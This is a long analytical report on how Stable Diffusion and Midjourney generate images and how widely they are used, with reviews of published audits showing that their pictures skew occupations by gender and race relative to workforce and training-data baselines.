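# Stable Diffusion and Midjourney: how widely they are used, and the evidence that they amplify stereotypes and produce explicit images

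## How the two systems work and what "amplify" means

Stable Diffusion and Midjourney are text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description called a prompt. A prompt can be four words or a paragraph with instructions about lighting, lens and style. The picture is usually ready in under a minute. Midjourney opened to the public on July 12, 2022, and Stable Diffusion on August 22. Artists have used them for quick drafts, architects for mood boards and advertisers for brainstorming.

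Researchers and journalists soon reported that the systems' pictures of people seemed to follow stereotypes, often more strongly than the real world does, and that the systems produced sexual pictures, sometimes when nobody had asked for one. To judge these reports, readers need to know roughly how the systems make a picture. They also need a baseline to compare the pictures with, because "amplify" means little without one.

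### Makers and versions

Stable Diffusion came out of university research. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of CompVis, a computer vision laboratory at LMU Munich, led the work. Stability AI donated the computing time. Several of the researchers later joined the company, which has released every version since 2.0.

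Midjourney has always belonged to Midjourney, Inc., a San Francisco company led by David Holz. Users at first typed their prompts to a bot on the chat platform Discord, and they can now also use a website. The service generates four pictures for each prompt.

| Year | Stable Diffusion | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.1 to 1.4 (August), 1.5 (October), 2.0 (November), 2.1 (December) | V1 (February), V2 (April), V3 (July), V4 (November) |
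| 2023 | XL 1.0 (July), XL Turbo (November) | V5 (March), V5.1 (May), V5.2 (June), V6 (December) |
| 2024 | 3 (February, as a preview), 3.5 (October) | V6.1 (July) |
| 2025 | – | V7 (April) |
| 2026 | – | V8.0 (March, as a test version), V8.1 (April), V8.2 (July) |

Some of these steps were small. Runway, for example, built Stable Diffusion 1.5 by training 1.2 further. Others produced effectively new models. Stability AI trained 2.0 from scratch, made XL about three and a half times as large as its predecessors and, for version 3, replaced the central network with one of a different design. A finding about version 1.4 is therefore weak evidence about 3.5 until somebody repeats the test on the newer version.

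Midjourney users get the default version unless they choose another, so the default matters most. According to Midjourney's help page *Version*, V6 was the default from February to July 2024, V6.1 from then until June 2025, and V7 after that. Midjourney later moved the default from V7 to V8.1. The current default is V8.2, according to *Midjourney API*, a page by Apiframe, a firm that resells access to the service. In its announcement of the new model, *Version 8.2*, Midjourney promised bolder pictures, fewer low-quality ones and better "personalization", which adapts the output to each user's taste. The announcement does not discuss how the model depicts people.

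### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It makes a picture by removing noise, step by step, from something that starts out entirely random, and it learned to do this from real pictures with captions. During training the developers' program took a picture, added a known amount of random noise, and had a neural network predict that noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. It then adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to shrink the error

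‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise the program added, z_t the noisy picture, t the stage of noising, c the encoded caption and ε_θ the network's prediction. CompVis reports in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* that it made hundreds of thousands of such adjustments, each on a batch of 2,048 pictures. By the end, the network could work on noise with no picture underneath.

The denoising network works on a compressed version of the image rather than on its pixels. Another network, the autoencoder, compresses an image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, into a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four values each. This reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384, one forty-eighth as many. The compression loses some detail, but it is a large part of why the model can run on a home computer.

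When a user enters a prompt, a text encoder turns it into numbers that the denoising network can use. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The developers did not change CLIP's weights, so any association CLIP had learned between a job title and a type of face carried over. OpenAI published the weights without the training pictures, so even the open versions of Stable Diffusion 1 contain a part whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. Version 2 uses a different encoder, OpenCLIP.

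The program then fills the 64-by-64 grid with random numbers determined by a starting value called the seed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts model files and maintains the Diffusers software for running them, explains in *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* that the same seed gives the same picture every time. A different seed gives a different picture for the same words, so anyone who wants to know what the model tends to do with a prompt has to run it with many seeds.

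The program then denoises the grid in steps. At each one, the network uses the prompt to predict the noise, and the program removes some of it. Broad layout, such as the position of a head and shoulders, emerges early, and fine texture emerges late. Hugging Face recommends 50 steps, while *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook from Calvin University, uses 30.

Left to itself this procedure follows the prompt only loosely, so the program exaggerates the prompt's influence. At each step it computes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them:

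ε_used = ε_without + g × (ε_with − ε_without)

The number g is the guidance scale. At g = 1, the program uses the prediction with the prompt unchanged. The usual examples set g to 7.5. If the network predicts 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it for one position in the grid, the program uses 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40, which is well beyond either prediction. To make the prediction without a prompt possible, CompVis withheld the caption for 10% of the training examples in the later rounds of version 1. High guidance makes pictures match their prompts better and resemble one another more. It could also contribute to stereotyping, because if the word "doctor" shifts the prediction towards a man, a high g multiplies that shift. The formula works on noise values and has no setting for gender, so experiments are needed to show whether this explains much of the skew in real outputs.

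After the last step, the decoder, the other half of the autoencoder, expands the grid into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The standard software then runs a safety checker, which Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists separately from the text encoder and the denoising network. According to the developers' description, reproduced by DeepInfra, a company that runs models for customers, the checker compares the finished picture with a fixed set of sexual or otherwise unsafe concepts, each with a hand-set threshold. If the picture exceeds the threshold for any concept, the user receives a black square. The developers kept the list of concepts secret to make the filter harder to get around.

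The checker runs after the model has generated an image, so it doesn't affect what the model produces. A user who switches it off gets the same image, unfiltered. The checker also doesn't affect stereotypes, because it tests only for unsafe content, not for who is in the picture.

Because of this pipeline, the model has to fill in details that the prompt leaves open. A reader can understand "a photo of a doctor" without picturing anyone in particular, but a photograph of a doctor's face has to show some skin colour, some apparent age and features that most viewers will take for a man's or a woman's. The denoising network must put a value in every position of the grid. Where the prompt gives no guidance, the values come from the random start and from whatever the training pictures and CLIP's captions linked with the word "doctor". Each seed produces one particular doctor, and a thousand seeds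 produce a distribution of skin colours, ages and apparent genders. Most studies of stereotyping measure this distribution.

A more specific prompt leaves fewer of these details to the model. "A photo of an elderly woman doctor" specifies age and gender, but not skin colour, clothes, expression or surroundings.

### Where the training pictures came from

Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in March 2022 with money from Stability AI and Hugging Face, among others.

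LAION started from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Its software searched each page's code for images and took the "alt text" as the caption. Alt text is a short description that a page's author can attach to an image, mainly for software used by blind readers and for when the image fails to load. LAION then used CLIP to score how well each caption fitted its image and discarded the poor matches. It sorted the remaining pairs by language and added other machine estimates, such as the chance that an image has a watermark. The images stayed on the web, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them.

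Nobody checked the pairs by hand, so the collection reflects who puts pictures on the web, how they label them, and which pairs CLIP filtered out. The labels are alt text, which a shop might use to name a product and a newspaper to name a politician. People who write it have little reason to mention a person's gender or skin colour if they find it unremarkable. Some of the images are pornographic or worse. CompVis acknowledged this when it warned that the model was unfit for products without extra safeguards.

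CompVis first trained version 1.1 on laion2B-en, the part of LAION-5B with English captions, and then on 170 million high-resolution images. For version 1.2, it used only the laion2B-en images that were at least 512 by 512 pixels, had a low estimated chance of a watermark, and had an "aesthetic score" above 5 out of 10. Version 1.3 had more training on the same selection. Version 1.4, which Stability AI recommended at the public launch, also started from 1.2 and finished training on LAION-Aesthetics v2 5+, a similar selection of about 600 million images. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, Stability AI trained version 2.0 from scratch on LAION-5B images with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5, after a filter had removed most of the sexual ones. Version 2.1 had further training with that filter set much more loosely, according to a model page on Hugging Face.

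Stability AI says that the aesthetic score came from a model that scored how "beautiful" an image was, based on ratings by Stable Diffusion's early testers. Those testers' taste therefore helped select the pictures of people used in much of version 1's later training. English captions also narrowed the selection. CompVis warned that communities using other languages were probably underrepresented, and that the model often defaults to "white and western cultures".

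### Open weights and a hosted service

Stability AI and its partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine. The first version needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory on an ordinary graphics card. Users can also make a fine-tuned variant by training a copy further on a few pictures of their own, to teach it one artist's style or one person's face.

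This leaves the developers with little power over what people do with the model. The licence forbids some uses, including harassment and the exploitation of minors, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes ethical and legal use as the user's responsibility. In the same post, the company says that its safety classifier is on by default and that users can readily adjust it. When someone runs the model on a private computer, nobody else sees the prompt, and a breach of the licence comes to light only if the image circulates. Stability AI can set and enforce rules on DreamStudio, its own online service, but it cannot recall or remotely update copies of the model already on other people's computers.

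Midjourney runs its model on servers it controls, so it can refuse a prompt, block an account or replace the model for all users in a day. Until May 2023 it filtered prompts with a list of banned words, which covered sexual terms and the names of some political and religious figures. It then switched to an AI system that evaluates each prompt as a whole. Such rules apply to everyone who uses the service, and if a rule is bad or the company applies it unevenly, users can do little besides complain or leave.

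Researchers, however, find Midjourney harder to study than Stable Diffusion. The company has published neither its weights nor its training data, and Apiframe notes that it has no official public interface through which other programs could send prompts. Outsiders can still type prompts, collect pictures and count what is in them, which is enough to show that the output is skewed, but finding the cause is much harder. With Stable Diffusion, a researcher can hold the seed fixed, change the guidance scale or swap the text encoder, and see how the people in the pictures change. The same skew in Midjourney might come from the training pictures, the house style or hidden processing of the prompt, and nobody outside the company can separate these. Outsiders also can't compare the generated pictures with the ones the model learned from.

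Studies of Midjourney are also difficult to repeat. Midjourney applies a default styling, which a setting named Raw removes, and offers each user a personal profile built from their ratings of pictures. Two researchers who leave their profiles on may get different results from the same prompt. Midjourney also retires old versions. When V8.1 became the default, the company kept the V8.0 test version available for two more weeks. By contrast, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 2022 still works exactly as it did then.

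### Three yardsticks for a skewed output

Stability AI states that version 2 of Stable Diffusion "mirrors and exacerbates biases" so much that viewers should be cautious whatever the prompt. It does not say what it compared the pictures with, and whether the same pictures count as mirroring a bias or exacerbating it depends on the comparison.

Suppose a model generates 1,000 pictures of lantern surveyors, an invented occupation, and viewers judge 100 of the people in them to be women, or 10%. Viewers can go only by appearance, since a generated person has no gender beyond what people perceive. Suppose also that women make up 25% of real lantern surveyors and 6% of the people in the training pictures with "lantern surveyor" in the caption.

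| Yardstick | Expected share of women | What a result of 10% means |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | Women appear a fifth as often as they would under parity |
| Workforce statistics | 25% | The pictures exaggerate the imbalance in the job |
| The training images | 6% | The model has slightly reduced the imbalance it learned from |

A newspaper could truthfully report that the model amplifies a stereotype, and the developer could truthfully reply that the model is less skewed than its data, because the newspaper is comparing the output with the workforce and the developer is comparing it with the training pictures. Different invented figures could reverse the two results. If women had made up 10% of the workforce and 30% of the training pictures, the output would have matched the workforce exactly but amplified the skew in the data, cutting women's share from 30% to 10%.

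Equal shares is the easiest standard to apply because it requires no statistics. It reflects a view about how pictures ought to look, which will suit someone who wants children to see women in every job but not someone who wants a realistic illustration. The standard is less clear for race than for gender, because the answer depends on how many categories one uses and whether each should get the same share or one that matches some population.

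Researchers who compare generated images with workforce statistics have to choose which population's statistics to use. A prompt for a surveyor names no country, and people use these models almost everywhere, so using American figures as the baseline assumes that the surveyor is American. The comparison is also inexact because official surveys usually record the gender or race that people report for themselves, while studies of generated images record what a viewer or classifier sees.

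In the strictest sense, a model "amplifies" a skew if it adds to the one in its training images, so testing for this requires comparing its output with those images. This is possible for Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, whose developers named their data, but not for Midjourney. Researchers must still decide which training images to include in the comparison. Version 1.4 was trained on several subsets of LAION-5B in turn, and the share of women may differ between them. Many pictures of a job also have captions that don't name it, and others have captions with extra words, such as "female", that the test prompt leaves out.

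The size of a gap also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. A drop from 25% to 10% is 15 points, or a factor of 2.5. A drop from 5% to 2% is the same factor but only 3 points, so studies that use different measures can rank the same two occupations differently. Small samples add uncertainty. With 1,000 pictures, a result of 10% is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 12%, which rules out the 6% in the training images. With 100 pictures, the range is about 5.5% to 17%, so the result would not establish that the model had reduced the skew, though the gap to the workforce figure would remain.

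The comparison is simpler for sexual pictures, because most users would expect none from a prompt with nothing sexual in it. Any rate above zero is therefore at least a small failure. Researchers can then check whether the rate is higher for prompts about women than for the same prompts about men.

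## How many people use them: company claims, court filings and estimates

A skew in a system's pictures matters more if many people make and see them, but no reliable count of users exists for Stable Diffusion or Midjourney. The published figures come from press releases, a lawsuit, investment researchers and marketing blogs. In these figures, a "user" can be someone who joined a chat server, opened an account, made a picture that day or pays for a subscription. Midjourney's chat server probably has more than ten times as many members as the company has paying customers.

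### What Stability AI claimed for Stable Diffusion

On October 17, 2022, eight weeks after the public launch, Stability AI (2022) announced that it had raised $101 million and said that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded and licensed Stable Diffusion. It also said that its DreamStudio service had "well over a million" registered users in more than 50 countries, who had made more than 170 million images. That is no more than 170 images per account, or about 3 million images a day if the service opened on the same day as the model. The company could take the DreamStudio figures from its own records, but a registered user may have visited only once.

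Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive, made a much larger claim: more than ten million daily active users "across all channels". That figure is not in the press release, and The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion startup Stability AI raises $101 million*, which attributes it to Mostaque, does not explain how it was calculated. It is hard to reconcile with the other numbers unless most of those people used other companies' apps or private copies of the model. Stability AI had no way to observe private copies, so at least part of the ten million must have been a guess. The month before, OpenAI had announced only a little over one million users in total for its rival system, DALL-E 2. Mostaque was also speaking for a company that investors had just valued at $1 billion. The claim could still be true, since free software can spread further than its maker can track, but it is weak evidence of how many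 people used the model.

The claim also changed as others repeated it. Everypixel Journal's *People Are Creating an Average of 34 Million Images Per Day*, an August 2023 estimate by a stock-image search company, cites Mostaque for "more than 10 million users" but omits the word "daily", so the figure reads as a total number of users.

### Why nobody can count private users

Stability AI can log every image made on DreamStudio, but people who run their own copy of the model don't report their use to anyone, so outsiders can count only downloads.

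The most precise number comes from Civitai, a website where people share fine-tuned variants of Stable Diffusion, including some that imitate real people. Civitai told Everypixel Journal in 2023 that people had downloaded models from the site 213,994,828 times. The ten most popular models made up only 2% of weekly downloads, so use was spread across many variants.

Nobody can convert that figure into a number of people, because a hobbyist may download forty variants and keep using three, while a firm may download one file and build a phone app for a million customers who don't know which model it uses. Many people may use the models through such apps. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, lists Leonardo.Ai among the services built around open-source models. According to EliteContentMarketer's *AI Image Generation Statistics 2026* (2026), a marketing blog's collection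 of figures, Leonardo.Ai's users were making 4.5 million images a day in late 2023. A survey would not solve the problem either, because respondents would have to know which models their apps use.

The Civitai figure is now more than three years old. A newer total would be harder to interpret, because other companies, such as Black Forest Labs, have since published open models that compete with Stable Diffusion.

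### Midjourney's 21 million "users"

The most quoted figure for Midjourney comes from a lawsuit that Disney and Universal filed in June 2025, accusing the company of copying their characters. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) states that Midjourney had "nearly 21 million users as of September 2024". The legal press repeated the number, including IPWatchdog in *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service*.

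In a footnote to their court filing, Disney and Universal credit their figures for Midjourney's users and revenue to three web articles rather than to the company's records: a news story by TechCrunch and statistics pages by DemandSage and SEO.AI. TechCrunch published its story in August 2024, so the September count presumably came from one of the statistics pages.

The figure probably comes from the member count of Midjourney's Discord server. Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups, and the news outlet The Information have both given membership figures for it. DemandSage still publishes a similar number but labels it differently.

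| Date | Figure | What it supposedly counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 15 million | Registered users | Everypixel Journal |
| September 2024 | Nearly 21 million | Users | Disney and Universal |
| May 2025 | Over 21 million | Members of the Discord server | Contrary Research |
| March 2026 | 19.4 million | Followers of the Discord group | The Information |
| Undated | 19.83 million | Registered users | DemandSage |
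| September 30, 2026 | 18,549,810 | Members of the Discord server | EliteContentMarketer |

Joining the server is free, and members stay on the list until they leave, even if they never make a picture. The count also misses some customers, because Midjourney opened its website to all subscribers in August 2024 and people can now pay for the service without using Discord. The drop of about 12% since May 2025 could therefore mean that people have lost interest, or only that they have moved to the website.

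Figures for active users are even less reliable. On September 30, 2026, 555,136 members were online, about 3% of the total, but this counts anyone who had Discord open, even if they were using it for something else. Everypixel Journal cited an estimate of 1.5 to 2.5 million active members "at any given time" in 2023. DemandSage now gives 1.2 to 2.5 million daily active users, but it may be repeating the older estimate, since the upper ends match.

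EliteContentMarketer warns that membership is not the same as usage, but its passage on the lawsuit calls the 21 million users *subscribers*. That cannot be right, because Midjourney's cheapest plan costs $96 a year. At that price, 21 million subscribers would bring in at least $2 billion a year, nearly seven times the revenue that Disney and Universal allege for 2024.

### How many people pay

Midjourney is a private company that has never raised outside capital, and its revenue figures are also second-hand. Latka, a database of company finances, attributes the figure of $50 million for 2022 to The Decoder, $200 million for 2023 to an estimate by The Information, $300 million for 2024 to Forbes, and $500 million for 2025 to an estimate by a site called ARR Club. Disney and Universal use the 2023 and 2024 figures in their complaint. They write in the body that Midjourney "reportedly" made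 $300 million in 2024, but leave out "reportedly" in the introduction.

The $500 million figure is the weakest of the four. ARR Club produced it in May 2025, so it cannot record the whole year's sales, but AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives it as Midjourney's revenue without qualification.

Revenue does help to narrow down the number of subscribers, because the prices are public. The four plans cost $10, $30, $60 and $120 a month, according to Tools.us.org's *Midjourney Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* (2026), and paying yearly brings the cheapest down to $8. Sacra estimates that subscribers pay about $30 a month on average and that there are about 1.4 million of them. Together those numbers imply

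1,400,000 × $30 × 12 = $504 million a year

Yet Sacra puts annual recurring revenue at $200 million. The subscriber count, average payment and revenue can't all be right for the same date. If 1.4 million people paid $200 million a year, the average was $11.90 a month, barely more than the price of the cheapest plan. If the average was $30, there were about 556,000 subscribers. It seems most likely that the figures come from different dates. Sacra labels the revenue as 2023 but also describes events from August 2025, and 1.4 million subscribers paying $30 a month would bring in $504 million a year, very close to the revenue figure in circulation for 2025.

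The same division gives a number of subscribers for each reported revenue. The last column is an upper limit that assumes every subscriber chose the cheapest plan and paid yearly.

| Year | Reported revenue | Subscribers at $30 a month | Subscribers at $8 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million | 139,000 | 521,000 |
| 2023 | $200 million | 556,000 | 2.1 million |
| 2024 | $300 million | 833,000 | 3.1 million |
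| 2025 | $500 million | 1.4 million | 5.2 million |

These numbers are based on Midjourney's total revenue, some of which may not come from subscriptions. The company also sells extra computing time at $4 an hour, and in August 2025 it announced a deal to license technology to Meta, so the true numbers could be lower. They could also be higher if a revenue figure leaves out the share that Discord takes, which The Information reported in an earlier article. Disney and Universal's claim of "millions of subscribers" is possible, but only if the average price is low. Two million people paying a total of $300 million a year would each pay an average of $12.50 a month.

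Latka's own customer count also doesn't fit its revenue figure. It lists 100,000 customers and annual revenue of $200 million, which works out to about $167 a month per customer, more than the most expensive plan costs.

### Estimates of how many images exist

Everypixel Journal made the best-known attempt to count images instead of users. It estimated that people had made more than 15 billion images with text-to-image models by August 2023. It attributed about 12.6 billion of these, or 80%, to Stable Diffusion and products built on it, and 964 million to Midjourney.

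For Midjourney, it started from another site's estimate that the Discord server received 20 to 40 jobs a second. It used 30 a second, or roughly 2.5 million a day, and multiplied that by the number of days since launch. This overcounts the early months, when Midjourney had fewer users than in 2023. It also undercounts images by treating each job as one, although Midjourney returns four for each prompt. The 2.5 million jobs would yield 10 million images if every job were a new prompt, but some jobs only enlarge or alter an existing image. The job rate is believable, because it comes to about 135 jobs a month for each of the 556,000 subscribers implied by the 2023 revenue, and the cheapest plan allows roughly 200.

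The Stable Diffusion estimate is less reliable. Everypixel Journal extrapolated from Midjourney to estimate that Stability AI's own channels produced 2 million images a day, or 690 million in all. The company's count for DreamStudio's first weeks implies a higher rate, 3 million a day. The largest part of the estimate, more than 11 billion images, covers models that people had downloaded from GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai. Everypixel Journal first applied Midjourney's trends to these models, then revised the result when Civitai sent its download figures. It did not publish how many images it assumed per download, although the total depends mainly on that number. If the true number of images per download were half as large, Stable Diffusion's share would fall from about 80% to about 70%. Also counting four pictures for each Midjourney job would lower it further, to about 55%.

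Stable Diffusion probably led in 2023, but the 80% figure deserves little trust. Everypixel Journal listed the limits of its method and called the audience of products built on the model "incalculable". designboom's *from 150 years to 12 months* reported the total as more than 150 billion images in a single year, but it quoted the same average of 34 million a day, which comes to about 12 billion a year.

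Nobody has published a newer worldwide count, according to EliteContentMarketer. More recent numbers come from individual companies, which count their output in different ways. Adobe, for example, reported 24 billion "assets" made with its Firefly models by June 2025, but these include video and audio.

### How the market had changed by 2026

The largest producers of images are now general-purpose assistants. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images with it in the first days. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported more than 3 billion images a week. Eight weeks later, its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the figure at 4 billion, or about 570 million a day. The later figure also covers Codex, the company's coding tool, which may explain part of the rise. Chief executive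 Sam Altman announced that people in India had made more than a billion images within a month of an earlier release, according to Rediff's *ChatGPT Image Generation Crosses 1 Billion Milestone In India* (2026). That is about as many per day as Everypixel Journal had estimated for the whole world in 2023.

Li (2026) reported in *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what's next* that Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in August 2026 and was producing over 150 million images a day. The monthly figure includes users who don't make images. The daily figure is consistent with Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), which reported that the company's Nano Banana image models had produced more than 50 billion images by May. Google has also put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos combined, according to Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have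 more than 1 billion users each* (2026).

The available figure for Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's SpaceX, is 117 million users in March, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). It comes from the company's stock market filing, which covers anyone who used a Grok feature that month and does not separate out those who made images. SpaceX has since laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

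At their November rate, OpenAI's users make as many images in four weeks as Everypixel Journal estimated all systems together had made up to August 2023. OpenAI's tools and Gemini together produce more than 720 million images a day. To reach a tenth of the three companies' combined output, Midjourney would need to produce about 80 million a day, eight times the highest estimate of its 2023 rate. Midjourney's share of image output has therefore almost certainly shrunk, although its reported revenue kept growing until at least 2025 and The Information described it as profitable in March 2026.

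Stable Diffusion's current output is unknown. Even if OpenAI and Google were its only competitors, it would have to produce about 2.9 billion images a day to keep an 80% share, about 80 times the daily average that Everypixel Journal estimated for its first year. Nothing published suggests growth on that scale. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney probably produced most AI images when researchers audited them in 2022 and 2023, but they very likely account for a minority of new ones now.

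## Prompting experiments on Stable Diffusion: occupations, traits and nationality

The first audits of Stable Diffusion, from 2022 and 2023, mostly followed one design. Researchers took a prompt such as "a photo of the face of a ..." and filled the blank with one word at a time. They generated dozens or hundreds of pictures for each word, sorted the people in them by perceived gender, race or skin tone, and compared the shares with a benchmark, usually American workforce statistics. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers on bias in text-to-image models and found that most relied on hand-written prompts. Thirty-two of the papers covered gender, and 23 of those tested occupations. Only six covered geography or culture, so there is much more evidence about jobs than about nationality.

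### What a one-word change can establish

The design is a controlled experiment in which only one word changes. If "housekeeper" gives only women and "software developer" almost only men, the difference must come from that word or from chance. With 100 pictures per word, a share near 50% can vary by chance by about ten percentage points either way, and with 300 pictures by about six. Most gaps that the early studies reported are much larger.

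The result applies to one version of the model and one wording, and it does not show how often people type such a prompt. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) studied the prompts of real users, including 2.2 million written for Stable Diffusion. Few users wrote prompts like those used in audits. About 30% of the Stable Diffusion prompts contained the word "detailed", 22% named ArtStation, a website where artists show their work, and 19% contained "portrait". Many users also named a painter or a celebrity.

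It is hard to know how much style words and artists' names in prompts affect stereotypes. Words about lighting and brushwork do not specify whether a nurse is a man or a woman, so the model may fill in that detail just as it does for a bare sentence. An artist's name may also bring in the sort of people that artist tended to paint. A test with bare sentences cannot separate these possibilities, but it does show what the model fills in when the user gives no hint.

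### Occupations

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues ran one of the earliest of these audits, reported in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022). They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its default settings and generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations from the prompt "A photo of the face of [occupation]". Other wordings gave similar results, and they chose this one because it produced the clearest faces. A fifth of the pictures for "taxi driver" still showed empty taxis, and they removed these pictures by hand.

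To sort the faces they used the half of CLIP that reads images, which turns each picture into a long list of numbers, or vector. They took portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset, a research collection whose subjects had stated their own gender and race, and averaged the vectors for each category. Each generated face then received the label of the average it most resembled. The measure of resemblance was cosine similarity,

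cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The options for race were white, Black and Asian, so a face that viewers might call Latino or Middle Eastern had to go into one of those three.

By this measure, 99% of the software developers were white, while 56% of American software developers described themselves that way. All the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were women. With no exceptions in 100 pictures, the true share of women in the model's output was very probably above 96%. Women hold most of these jobs in the United States, but men hold some of them.

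The results for cooks and chefs are harder to explain as simple exaggeration. In the American workforce, a larger share of cooks than of chefs is white, but the pictures showed mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs. Chefs earn nearly twice as much, and Bianchi and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to associate whiteness with prestige, in addition to learning the actual make-up of each job. One pair of occupations is weak support for such a general claim, though the pay pattern also appeared elsewhere in their results. Software developers and pilots were whiter and more male in the pictures than in the workforce statistics, while housekeepers were less white and more female.

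Bianchi and colleagues justified using an American benchmark by saying that the training data had been compiled in the United States. That is truer of OpenAI's CLIP than of LAION-5B, a German project. They also chose several of the ten occupations because earlier research had studied them or because the workforce was already lopsided. Because the ten jobs were hand-picked, the study shows that extreme amplification happens but not how common it is.

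In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tested 146 occupations from US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists. They objected to labelling the generated faces by gender or ethnicity, because a program that does so imposes its makers' categories. Their method avoids such labelling in four steps.

1. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that did state an identity, of the form "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". Seventeen options for ethnicity and four for gender, each including one that left it unstated, gave 68 prompts, with ten pictures for each from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2.
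2. BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, turned each picture into a vector, and a clustering program sorted the vectors into 24 groups by similarity alone.
3. They generated a second collection from prompts that named only a profession, such as "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician", and placed each of these pictures in one of the 24 groups.
4. For each group, they looked up which identity words had been most common in the prompts behind its original members.

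The researchers can say only that a face was grouped with pictures that came mostly from prompts for white men. They don't have to decide whether the face itself is a white man's. The largest group fits that description and contains 40% of all the profession pictures from the three systems.

To compare the pictures with the workforce, Luccioni and colleagues ranked the 146 professions by share of women and divided them into fifths, then did the same by share of Black workers. The table shows the share of pictures in groups where "woman" or "Black" was a prominent prompt word.

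| Fifth of professions | Women in US workforce | Version 1.4 | Version 2 | Black workers in US workforce | Version 1.4 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest share | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Second | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 4.9% |
| Middle | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Fourth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 14.4% | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Highest share | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 22.1% | 16.8% | 16.1% |

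Across a broad list of jobs, Stable Diffusion's pictures tilted towards men. Women's share fell most in professions with about as many women as men, which came out two-thirds male or more. Even the jobs with the most women showed slightly fewer women on average than in reality, so the model did not push every occupation further in the direction it already leaned. Nurses and housekeepers, who were all female in the pictures, were exceptions. The table may understate the extremes a little, because pictures put in the wrong group pull both ends towards the middle.

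The table's figures for Black workers need more caution, because they could well overstate the share of pictures that viewers would see as showing Black people. Luccioni and colleagues counted a group if "Black" was among its four most prominent ethnic terms, and one of those groups also drew on prompts for Southeast Asian and Indigenous people.

A second method, in which a different program captioned every picture, gave nearly the same totals for women. Among captions that mentioned a gender, 38% for version 1.4 and 33% for version 2 mentioned a woman, compared with averages of 39% and 34% across the five rows in the table. The workforce average was 47%. Version 2 was more skewed than 1.4 on both measures, and DALL-E 2 was more skewed than either. Across the three systems, women's share fell furthest below their share of the workforce for clerks, data entry keyers and real estate brokers,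 and exceeded it for singers, cleaners and dispatchers.

Luccioni and colleagues then repeated the comparison on eleven of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, all derived from Stable Diffusion. The diversity of the results depended on each model's further training, so a finding about the official release may not apply to the fine-tuned variants that many people run.

Dina Bass and Leonardo Nicoletti of Bloomberg brought the design to general readers in 2023. They describe their test in the Marketplace interview *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023), and the education company DeepLearning.AI summarises the method in *Stable Biases*. The reporters chose seven well-paid and seven poorly paid occupations and added three words related to crime ("inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist"). They generated 300 faces for each, or 5,100 in all. They judged gender by eye, with "ambiguous" as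 a third option. For skin tone, they averaged the colour of the skin pixels in each picture and matched the result to a six-step scale that dermatologists use.

| Occupation | Women in the pictures | Women in the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 7% | 39% |
| Judge | 3% | 34% |
| Engineer | 1 picture of 300 | 14% |

Doctors show the widest gap in percentage points and engineers the widest as a ratio. Women's share of the images exceeded their share of the American workforce in only four of the fourteen occupations, which fits the general tilt towards men in the larger study. Those four were cashier, dishwasher, housekeeper and social worker, all poorly paid, although the reporters had picked the fourteen occupations by pay and not at random.

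Bass told Marketplace that the comparison with American figures was imperfect because the model had learned from pictures from around the world. This objection casts more doubt on the size of the skew than on its direction. It could fully explain the results for judges only if about 97% of judges worldwide were men. When Bloomberg asked about the skew, Stability AI did not dispute it and replied that all AI models have biases that reflect their training data.

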